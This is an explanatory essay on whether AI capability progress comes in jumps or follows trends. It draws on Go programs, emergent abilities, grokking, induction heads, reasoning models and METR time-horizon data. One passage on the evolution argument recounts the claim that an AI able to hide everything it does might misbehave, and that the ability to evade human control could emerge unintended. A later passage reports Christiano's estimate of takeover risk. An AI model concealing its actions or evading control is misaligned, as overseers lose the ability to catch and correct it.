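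Christiano and Yudkowsky did disagree about whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a competition for school students, by 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of the 2022 to 2025 contests. They bet one "bit" of credibility, meaning that a neutral observer who had trusted them equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano if an AI won gold. A commenter on that post calculated that if no AI won gold, the balance should shift only to about 1.08 to 1 in Christiano's favour, because both had thought a medal unlikely.

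In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), although only Google had officially entered, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). The result supports Yudkowsky's view, but it is weak evidence of a jump, because fast, continuous progress could also have reached that standard. Both systems solved the same five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) found those five no harder than problems AI could already solve, and the sixth much harder than any AI had solved.

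### A missing insight, uneven skills and payoff thresholds

The argument from evolution is one of about a dozen in AI Impacts' review. Grace (2018) introduced the collection in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, published the same day as Christiano's essay. Grace did not find any of the arguments very compelling, but suspected that something was missing because many people who had thought about the subject disagreed.

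One argument for a jump is that intelligence may depend on a single simple insight, and discovering it could bring enormous progress in one step. If developers already have the insight, they may mainly need more computing power, which usually arrives gradually. AI Impacts objects that people have invented many simple things, few of which caused large jumps. The transformer, the 2017 neural network design behind modern chatbots, is probably the best candidate so far for such an insight. Yet Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that researchers can draw graphs on which it was only a modest improvement over competing designs, even though AI became far more useful in practice.

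Another argument for a jump is that an AI's skills are uneven. Suppose a job requires success at ten skills, and an AI has a 99% chance of succeeding at each of nine but only a 10% chance at the last. It would complete the job about 9% of the time. Raising only the last chance to 90% would increase that to about 82%. By then the AI may be far better than people at some of the other nine skills, so it would start applying all of those abilities to the job at once.

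AI Impacts replies that people can often supply the missing skill themselves. In the example, a person who succeeded at it 95% of the time would bring the combined rate to 87%, so much of the benefit would arrive before the AI learned the skill. Similarly, drivers used computer navigation long before cars could drive themselves. But an AI that works a hundred times faster than a person gains little from its speed if it has to wait for that person at every step. Learning the missing skill could then make the work suddenly much faster, even if its quality hardly changed.

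Payoffs can have thresholds too. A slightly better boat may be the first to reach the next island. AI Impacts replies that if a gun were a hundred times more valuable once its bullets exceeded 500 metres a second, manufacturers would spend up to a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed might then jump while value for money rose smoothly. Nuclear weapons roughly fit this pattern, with a huge jump in explosive power per kilogram and no obvious one per dollar.

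Christiano's reply to the argument from evolution is more convincing for commercially useful skills that developers know about and want than for dangerous ones they are not trying to produce. Nobody sells the ability to evade human control, so competition gives no reason to expect it to develop smoothly. It could emerge as a by-product of selection for something else, as technology did in evolution. In the 2021 debate, Yudkowsky argued that an AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing would have reason to behave well, because its operators would catch it otherwise, while one that could hide everything might misbehave. A small gain in concealment could then produce a large change in behaviour.

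### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

Both sides cite the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Yudkowsky treats this as a clear break in the trend. Christiano thought the surprise was exaggerated and checked it against researchers' graph of Go programs, published before AlphaGo existed.

Go programs had improved by about one stone a year from 1980. A stone is a measure of playing strength worth about 230 Elo points, and a player with a 200-point lead wins roughly three games in four. The AlphaGo version of late 2015 was four or five stones stronger than the best program of 2012, close to what the old trend predicted. AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely by playing against itself, departed further from the trend in 2017. Christiano calls it AlphaZero, the name of a later version that also plays chess and shogi.

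Christiano estimated that the 2017 program was about 3,200 Elo points stronger than the best program of 2012. At the earlier rate of about 200 points a year, that gain would have taken 16 years instead of five, which put the program 11 years ahead of trend. More powerful hardware during play explained at least two of those 11 years, and games between versions of the same program tend to exaggerate differences in rating. Christiano first estimated the lead over the trend at about five or six years but finally put it at about ten, and acknowledged that the first estimate had also understated the progress needed to reach Lee Sedol's level.

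A ten-year jump is large for AI, so the remaining dispute is mainly about its cause. Christiano attributes the jump to investment, since individual programmers had set most of the earlier records before a large laboratory arrived with far more staff and computing power. On this view, similar leaps should be rare where large laboratories already compete. Yudkowsky answers that companies were already spending billions on software in 2015, just not on Go, and that the decisive work on general AI might also begin in a neglected area.

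AI Impacts had not investigated the case, but said it would consider further jumps more likely if there had been one substantial jump in recent AI on a measure that people had already worked to improve. Progress in Go appears to include such a jump, though the earlier effort to improve Go programs was small. It is better evidence about fields that large AI companies have neglected than about coding or general language ability, where they have competed for years.

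### Gradual progress can still be fast

Even if Christiano is right that progress will be gradual, there may be little time to react. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares gradual AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. The researcher Tom Davidson's model has no sudden jump, yet AI goes from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years. It becomes significantly superhuman within another year. Yudkowsky and Soares think a sudden transition is fairly likely but say their argument that AI is dangerous does not depend on it.

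Christiano's warnings have become much more urgent. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) gives the full argument. Christiano estimates that if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, the chance of a takeover would be "something like a coin flip". Christiano hopes the real figure is much lower, and stresses that any number is a subjective opinion, not based on a quantitative model.

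The second lecture was about speed. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that Christiano saw no evidence that progress would slow within four years and thought AI's growing role in AI research could cause rapid acceleration. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) adds that he had raised his probability of sustained acceleration from 50% to about two thirds in two months, based on data that inspired little confidence. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) notes that, apart from the timing, Christiano might have described much the same future in 2016.

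One of the lecture's examples was a benchmark of freelance jobs that take people about ten hours. According to Infobae, the share of these jobs that AI completed acceptably rose from under 2% to about 40% in the year to November 2026. As with the AIME scores, a steady rise in the underlying ability could produce a surge like this.

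## Abilities that appear suddenly as language models grow

Developers often train a family of language models that share a design but differ greatly in size. As the models get larger, their training loss, which measures how badly they predict the next piece of text, falls smoothly. But on some tests, all the smaller models in a family did no better than guessing, while the largest did far better.

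*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) collected dozens of such cases. Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating the smaller models' results. They measured size mainly by training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model.

Arithmetic is the best-known example. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of compute, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models did the same at 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models from three families did no better than guessing on average when they had about 10 billion parameters or fewer, but did substantially better with 70 to 280 billion.

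Some techniques also helped only large models. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its intermediate steps, helped with mathematical word problems only in models with about 100 billion parameters or more. Training models to follow instructions made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, but made those with about 100 billion better.

An early failure could be misleading. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's developers thought the model's design might be to blame and suggested trying a different one. Google's larger PaLM model, which had 540 billion parameters and much the same design, later beat chance. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) conclude more generally in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* that a measured limitation is evidence about one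 model on one date.

Abilities also appeared at different sizes in different models. On 14 tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and differences in design as possible reasons. A forecast based on size alone could therefore be too early or too late.

### All-or-nothing scoring

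Wei and colleagues saw that strict scoring could hide gradual progress. On six of the tasks, as models grew, even small ones assigned more probability to the right answer while their scores stayed near chance. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo developed this observation into a general explanation for sudden jumps in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023).

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, such as a word or a digit. Suppose the model's chance of getting each token right, p, rises smoothly as the model grows. If an answer has L tokens and the test gives credit only when all are right, the model's expected score is about p^L. The table applies this formula to an answer that needs ten correct tokens.

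| Accuracy per step | Average number of correct steps | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

When accuracy per step rises from 80% to 99%, the number of correct steps grows by about a quarter, but the number of correct answers grows more than eightfold. The formula also fits Wei and colleagues' list, in which GPT-3 could do three-digit sums at 13 billion parameters but four- and five-digit sums only at 175 billion.

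Small tests make the effect look sharper. A model with 50% accuracy per step gets about one whole answer in a thousand right. On a test of 100 questions, it would score zero about nine times out of ten and appear to have no ability.

Large gaps between model sizes can also make gradual improvement look sudden. The four GPT-3 models that Schaeffer and colleagues could test had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The last step is a 26-fold increase, and training compute grew by roughly the same factor. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment for governments with contributions from over 100 experts, estimates that the compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, a 26-fold increase takes about two years. Charts of emergent abilities show model size rather than dates, so an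 ability that seems to appear suddenly between one model and the next may have developed gradually over two years' worth of growth in compute.

In the first of three tests of their explanation, Schaeffer and colleagues gave the GPT-3 models two-digit multiplications and four-digit additions. The models seemed to learn the longer sums suddenly when only fully correct answers counted. But the same outputs showed smooth improvement when the researchers counted the digits they would have to change, add or delete to correct each answer. With many more test questions, even the smallest model gave fully correct answers more often than chance.

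They then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that was the source of many of the claimed abilities. Over 92% of the claims relied on one of two scoring rules. One required the answer to match the correct text exactly. The other gave credit on multiple-choice questions only if the model rated the right option as the most likely. Under the second rule, if a question has two options and the model's probability for the right one rises from 45% to 55%, its score goes from no credit to full credit. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when the researchers used the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer.

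Finally, the researchers produced the effect on purpose in networks that process images, where nobody had reported emergent abilities. For example, networks got steadily better at reconstructing pictures as their size increased. But when the researchers counted only the reconstructions with an error below a chosen cutoff, the larger networks seemed to gain the ability suddenly.

The formula assumes that errors at different steps are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is false. At the opposite extreme, a model would get every step right on 80% of problems and every step wrong on the rest. Its accuracy would be 80% on both steps and whole answers, so strict scoring would create no surge. Schaeffer and colleagues also say that their work does not rule out emergent abilities in language models, and shows only that some of the claimed ones look like products of the analysis.

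### What the scoring argument leaves open

A different scoring method can make progress look smooth, but *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) notes that the measure that matters in many practical and policy settings is all-or-nothing. The same applies to dangerous skills, since an attack that needs ten correct steps may do no harm until somebody gets all ten right.

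The scoring argument does explain how steady progress can produce one surge after another. At 99% accuracy per step, a model completes 90% of ten-step tasks but only 37% of hundred-step tasks. At 99.9%, it completes 90% of hundred-step tasks too. The success rate at each task length rises suddenly, while the time horizon may follow a steady trend.

Some jumps also remain when performance is measured differently. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports tests on MMLU and C-Eval, another multiple-choice exam, using the Brier score and the probability of the correct option. Both measures, like accuracy, began to improve only after training loss had fallen below a certain level. Snell and colleagues likewise found that a jump on MMLU remained when they used probabilities. This may be partly because a model has to learn how to answer multiple-choice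 questions before its knowledge can affect the score.

Chance is another possible explanation for sudden jumps. To test it, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained the same small models hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its training data. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, with some models mostly succeeding and others mostly failing. The clusters remained when the researchers used a continuous measure of error.

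The share of training runs that succeeded rose mostly gradually with model size. A researcher who trained only one model of each size could see a sudden jump or a fairly smooth rise, depending on the random seeds. There was also a real threshold below which no model succeeded, but it was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

Zhao and colleagues found the same two clusters in an existing language model with half a billion parameters. They made 80 copies, randomly reset part of each copy's final layers, and retrained the copies on news text mixed with some exam questions. Some relearned how to answer multiple-choice questions and others did not, whereas copies of a model three times as large relearned consistently. Developers of frontier models cannot afford to repeat a full training run dozens of times, so whether a skill appears in one model or only in the next may be partly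 luck.

### Grokking: sudden success after long practice

The experiments described so far compare finished models. Researchers can also track a single model during training, where some changes are abrupt. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to fill in tables of arithmetic with remainders. In one experiment, a network was trained on half of the table for division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around after 96. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no information about its size or order.

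The network answered its training examples almost perfectly within 1,000 steps, but it had only memorised them. It showed very little ability on the other half of the table for 100,000 steps, and needed close to a million to master it. The researchers called this delayed success grokking.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens inside such a network. Theirs learned addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. The network had discovered a method based on rotation:

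1. It represents each number as an angle around a circle.
2. It combines the two angles to get the angle of the sum. Full turns make no difference, which takes care of the remainder.
3. It compares that angle with the angle of every possible answer and favours the closest match.

The network does this on five circles at once, each with a different angle per unit. A wrong answer may be close to the right one on one circle but is far from it on others, so the correct answer has the highest total. Removing the five corresponding signals from the network reduced its performance to chance, while removing everything else improved it slightly.

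Because the researchers knew the mechanism, they could look for it earlier in training. For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised the training examples. From then until about pass 9,400, it gradually built the rotation method, although its score on new examples hardly changed. That score rose suddenly only during the next 4,600 passes, when most of the learning was done and the network was shedding the memorised answers.

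This change happened because of weight decay, a common training rule that continually pulls a network's parameters towards zero. The rotation method gives correct answers with smaller parameters than memorisation does, so weight decay gradually shifts the network towards it. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok.

Grokking also depends on how much data the network has. Nanda and colleagues found that when a network had enough training examples, there was no delay between success on those examples and success on new ones. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic, so it is not an inevitable stage of learning. For frontier models, grokking is mainly evidence that a model can make steady internal progress while its test score stays flat. It is weaker evidence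 that such long delays will occur.

### Induction heads: two parts that work together

A second abrupt change occurs in ordinary language models. If a text mentions "Mrs Dalloway" and later has "Mrs" again, the next word is probably "Dalloway". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies the mechanism that makes this prediction. It uses attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one.

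Two heads in different layers work together. The first marks each token with the token before it, so "Dalloway" is marked as following "Mrs". When "Mrs" appears again, the second head, called the induction head, searches for a token with that mark, finds "Dalloway" and makes the model more likely to predict it next. Because this works for any pair of tokens, a model can use it on names it has never seen before.

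Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short period early in training. In the same period, the models gained most of their ability to use earlier text to predict later text, and the training loss showed a visible bump. When the researchers changed the models' design to shift when the heads could form, the improvement shifted too. Switching the heads off in small models removed much of the ability to use earlier text. For large models, the evidence is mostly correlational.

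This change is harder to attribute to scoring, because it appeared in a continuous measure. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tracked the probability that models gave to the right next token in a repeated sequence. That probability stayed very small for much of training, then rose sharply between one saved version of the model and the next. Either kind of head alone does little for this task, so the need for both helps to explain the abruptness.

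The researchers then copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the version just after the jump into the version just before it. This alone recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier model had lacked little except those patterns. They also compared ten training runs at each of five model sizes. The skill appeared at a different time in each run, and some of the smallest models never learned it. All ten runs learned it at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, and larger models usually learned it sooner.

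These jumps are real, but each involves a narrow skill in a small model. A frontier model may acquire many such skills at different times, so its average ability could still rise smoothly. A broad ability would jump only if many tasks depended on the same missing mechanism, as seems to happen with induction heads.

### Can anyone forecast emergence?

One way to predict when an ability will appear is to use training loss, which developers can predict quite accurately from the amount of compute. If an ability always appears at a certain loss, they can estimate when a future model will reach that loss. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests looking for such thresholds for advanced reasoning and strategic planning. But researchers have usually found a threshold by observing models that had already crossed it.

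Snell and colleagues tried to locate the threshold in advance. They fine-tuned weaker models, meaning that they gave them extra training on examples of the task. Fine-tuning made the ability appear in models that would otherwise have scored at chance, and more examples made it appear in still weaker ones. The researchers described the pattern with a formula:

E(D) = k(log D)^α + C

D is the number of examples, E is the training loss at which scores begin to rise, and the other three quantities are fitted to the results. They predicted when an ordinary model will have the ability by reducing D to the few examples that fit in a prompt.

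They tested the method on four benchmarks, including MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems. In the best cases, it correctly predicted the emergence of an ability using models trained with a quarter of the necessary compute. Bengio and colleagues report that training compute grows fivefold each year, so a fourfold increase takes about ten months. But they also estimate that better algorithms make training two to six times as efficient each year. If both trends continue, the method would give five to seven months' warning in those cases.

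That would still be useful, but larger models had already succeeded on the four benchmarks, so Snell and colleagues knew there was a threshold to find. The method also needs a suitable set of examples, so it cannot be used to predict an ability that nobody has thought to test.

Researchers have also looked inside models for early signs of a jump. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues could track hidden progress towards grokking but had no general way to predict when the jump would come. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, predicted the timing for induction heads in very small models. The early sign was the first of the two attention heads involved, which records the previous token. In 30 runs that differed only in their random seed, this head appeared a median of 975 steps before the full skill, or about 15% of the training run. A rule based on training loss ranked the runs equally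 well but gave only 50 steps' notice.

Howe then tested the forecasting rule, unchanged, on new runs. The skill appeared within the predicted interval in ten out of ten runs of a wider model, and in nine out of ten runs with a different artificial language. But the rule was less general than these results suggest, because halving the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each step, more than doubled the gap between the sign and the skill. Across 80 runs, a proportional rule worked better. The sign typically appeared after 84% of the time the skill took to appear.

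The early sign also gave false alarms. Howe made a language in which knowing the previous token was useful in itself, and trained ten models on it that could not develop induction. The early sign appeared in all of them. Requiring a second sign, a slight improvement in the model's behaviour, removed these false alarms. Both signs came from an understanding of how induction works, and nobody has a comparable account of skills such as planning a long project or finding flaws in software.

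Bengio and colleagues take an intermediate position on frontier models: "Specific capabilities can emerge unpredictably even as overall performance improves steadily." They add that researchers disagree about how unpredictable these jumps are and do not yet know whether the new methods will make them easier to forecast.

Their example is adding large numbers. Models improved sharply at this once people prompted them to work step by step, rather than simply as they grew. The formula for strict scoring gives a possible reason. Writing out the working replaces one very hard step with many easy ones, and if each easy step is reliable enough, the whole sum comes out right. An eight-digit addition becomes eight small sums, each with at most a 1 to carry.

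This jump came from a new way of using the models, with no increase in their size. Neither a chart of ability against size nor a forecast based on training loss would have predicted it, because the models themselves had not changed. Once someone finds such a method, people can apply it to existing models almost immediately. Developers later trained models to work this way by default, which produced the reasoning models of late 2024.

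## The arrival of reasoning models in late 2024

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first prominent reasoning model, in September 2024, and the full o1 in December. Both wrote out far longer reasoning than ordinary models did when users asked them to show their working.

### How reasoning models work

The training method is reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks, whose results a computer can check. Suppose a model makes sixteen attempts at a mathematics problem with a known answer, and a program finds that four of the final answers are correct. The training then adjusts the model to make reasoning like that in the four successful attempts more likely, and reasoning like that in the other twelve less likely. This process is repeated on a huge number of problems. For programming tasks, the checker runs the code against a set of tests. Nobody has to write example solutions or grade the individual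 steps.

The method requires a model that sometimes succeeds, because if all sixteen attempts fail, the checker can't show which was closest. This may be one reason the method worked only after ordinary models had become fairly good at mathematics and code.

Because the reward depends only on the final answer, the model can develop its own way of reasoning, and longer reasoning often helps. It lets the model split a problem into easier steps, detect mistakes and try other approaches. If a model with 90% accuracy per step learns to catch and correct half of its errors, its success rate on ten-step answers rises from about 35% to 60%.

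Longer reasoning also takes more computation. A language model does roughly the same amount of calculation for each token it writes, so an answer with 10,000 tokens of reasoning takes about a hundred times as much as one with 100. Before the new training, most of that extra computation would have been wasted, because ordinary models tended to go wrong in long chains of reasoning. The training made the extra computation useful, which is why the changes came together.

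Scores could rise quickly because developers did not have to build a larger model first. They could take an existing one, which had already learned a great deal of mathematics and programming, and use reinforcement learning to train it to apply that knowledge better. This extra training also took little computing power at first. Suppose the original training used 100 units of computing power and the reinforcement learning used 1. Increasing the reinforcement learning tenfold raises the total from 101 to 110. A second tenfold increase raises it to 200, and a third to 1,100. Developers could therefore scale up reinforcement learning much faster than total computing power, but only until it made up a large share of the total.

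*AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) reports that between the start and autumn of 2025, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, rose from about 5% to 25%. On FrontierMath it rose from about 10% to 25%. These gains came largely without bigger training runs and were most striking where answers are easy to check. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new direction for research.

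### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Rising scores do not show that progress sped up, because scores had been rising before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, tested this with four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI);
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, on which exponential growth is a straight line;
- an index that combines several mathematics benchmarks;
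- an index based on WeirdML V2, which asks models to write machine-learning code for unusual problems.

The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. In the formulas, y is the score, t is time, and the other quantities are fitted to the data.

| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | y = a + bt | Constant progress |
| Reasoning split | One line for ordinary models, another for reasoning models | A possible jump and a possible change of pace |
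| Piecewise linear | One line, or two that meet at a date the fit chooses | At most one change of pace |
| Log-augmented linear | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Acceleration that depends on p |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | Growth that compounds |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite capability at a finite date |

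A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still forecast badly, so the researchers tested each curve on data that had not been used to fit it. For the ECI, they first fitted the curves to models released up to June 2024 and measured how far the predictions were from the scores of later models. They then repeated the process, adding one observation each time, until they reached the end of the data. They had decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after each fit.

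More frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is. To guard against this, the researchers prepared the data in four ways, one of which filled in the days between record-setting models with a smooth line. They also checked whether leaving out individual observations changed the ranking of the curves. The main conclusions held in all of these checks.

On three of the four measures, progress since 2023 had clearly accelerated rather than following a single straight line. Across those three, separate lines for reasoning models and ordinary models fit the data best. In that fit, there was a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived, and their line was then two to three times as steep as the line for ordinary models.

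The evidence for acceleration is stronger than the evidence for a jump. On each measure, several smoothly accelerating curves, which contain no jump, also fit the data well. Epoch AI says that it therefore cannot give a precise growth rate. It also cannot separate the effects of reinforcement learning, written reasoning and extra computation per answer, because all three increased over the same few months.

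WeirdML was the exception. A single straight line fitted its data best, with no sign of acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions. The result may also reflect a lack of data, since the series covers only about a year before reasoning models arrived.

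Epoch AI warns that the three accelerating measures focus on programming and mathematics. Developers had deliberately worked on both, and computers can check answers in both. The speed-up may have been smaller in other fields, such as laboratory biology, where checking an answer can take weeks of physical work.

### METR's time horizons from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) estimates a similar doubling time of 196 days for the whole period, but 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The confidence interval for the 131-day figure runs from 107 to 161 days, which excludes the older rate.

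Part of the difference between these rates comes from the starting date. Ordinary models made little progress on this measure for some time after GPT-4, so a trend line that starts in 2024 starts low. One way to avoid this problem is to extend the old 196-day trend from GPT-4 and see how far ahead of it each later model was. The table makes this comparison with METR's estimates, taking the figures for o1 and Claude Opus 4.6 from Lee.

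| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval | Old trend's prediction | Months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | (start) | 0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | – | 33 minutes | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes | 44 minutes | 3 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | 52 minutes | 8 |
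| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours | 1.3 hours | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | 1.9 hours | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | 2.5 hours | 15 |

The first reasoning model was almost exactly on the old trend. Its successors were further and further ahead of that trend, which points to a trend break and not just a one-off jump. If the estimate for GPT-4 is wrong, all the leads shift by up to about seven months, but they still grow with successive models. From o1 to Claude Opus 4.5, horizons doubled about every 118 days, excluding any jump at o1 itself.

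The last row, for Claude Opus 4.6, is the least certain. Its confidence interval runs from seven months to two and a half years ahead of the old trend. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate, which Becker remembered as about 14.5 hours, to 8 or 20 hours.

The human times behind the chart are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to allow for this. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could make the doubling time itself wrong.

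### Why the series is becoming harder to extend

METR's warning about estimates above 16 hours dates from May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. More long tasks would help, but paying people to attempt them is expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more. Few experienced programmers can leave their jobs for a month to do one. Even in January, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest.

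METR has also started to rely on other kinds of evidence. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before the model's September release on five demanding tasks, including a contest to train a small language model on a limited budget and a test of judging conceptual arguments.

The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues combines longer tasks with ones that call for judgement. Newsroom America reports that progress was still exponential on tasks that a computer can check. The faster pace had therefore lasted for two years after o1. It might have faded by then if cheap increases in reinforcement learning had been its only cause. AI may also have been speeding up AI research by then, at least at Anthropic. On the tasks that call for judgement, models failed to design useful evaluations and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has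 often criticised AI benchmarks, welcomed the more open-ended tests and was not surprised by the results.

It is less clear how far the gains carry over to ordinary work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that real work at AI companies is much messier than METR's tasks, and that the gap is growing. Between June and October 2026, the length of tasks that AI could do inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than extensions of METR's chart predicted.

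OpenAI's figures for lower success rates look better. Between March and October, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In both months, the success rate was about ten percentage points lower on the tasks that were twice as long. The gain of about 23 points therefore equals about two doublings of task length in seven months, which is close to METR's recent pace. This rough calculation uses only four numbers, but it suggests that performance on real work lags behind performance on benchmarks more clearly in level than in rate of improvement.

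### GPT-4's long lead

GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and the lead has since changed hands 17 times. The median stay at the top has been about seven weeks, and o1 had the second-longest, at just over three months.

If several companies of similar strength each release models more often, the lead will change more often even if the frontier advances at the same rate, so short leads do not by themselves show faster progress. The Decoder notes that recent changes of leader have brought smaller gains than GPT-4 did.

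GPT-4 and o1 were different kinds of advance. GPT-4 was far ahead of its rivals, and then the frontier hardly moved for a year. In Ho and colleagues' data, Claude 3 Opus scored only 0.07 units more than GPT-4, on a scale where the frontier has risen by about 0.55 units a year. GPT-4 was ahead of the trend, which then caught up with it. Rivals overtook o1 much sooner, and the frontier kept rising quickly after its release.

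### A small jump and a larger trend break

The same data allow a rough estimate of the jump at o1. The best non-reasoning model in late 2024, the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 1.97. About two months later, o1 scored 2.28. At 0.55 units a year, that gain would have taken nearly seven months, so o1 was about five months ahead of trend. But the 0.55 figure includes the fast progress of the reasoning models themselves. Between GPT-4 and that version of Claude, the rate was only about 0.23 units a year, which would put o1 fourteen months ahead. That rate probably understates the earlier trend, because the starting point, GPT-4, was itself unusually far ahead of trend.

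Time horizons lead to a similar estimate. Ho and colleagues' formula for converting index scores into horizons gives about 15 minutes for the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At the old doubling time, reaching o1's 40 minutes from there would have taken about nine months, so o1 was seven or eight months ahead of the old trend. This may overstate its lead, because Fithian found that METR's tasks barely get more difficult between 2 and 30 minutes, and more than half of the increase from 15 to 40 minutes falls in that range.

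There was probably a jump of between five months and a little over a year compared with the ordinary models that came just before. Against the longer trend since 2019, o1 mostly made up for the slow period after GPT-4. The jump fairly clearly came from the new method and not from size, since GPT-4.5, a very large ordinary model that OpenAI released in February 2025, scored 2.09, while o1-mini, a small reasoning model from September 2024, scored 2.16.

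The trend break is better established than the jump. It appears in three of Epoch AI's four measures, and in METR's series even when the count starts at o1. By early 2026 it had probably also put the frontier further ahead of the old trend than the jump did. The evidence for both is much weaker outside programming and mathematics.

Someone who extended the seven-month trend from GPT-4 would have predicted o1's time horizon almost exactly, though METR did not publish that trend until March 2025. The speed-up afterwards was harder to foresee because, although the ingredients were public, forecasters had no earlier case from which to estimate their combined effect. In January 2025, Karnofsky wrote in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* that AI had matched people on many recent benchmarks, including tests of hard mathematics and science, much faster than expected.

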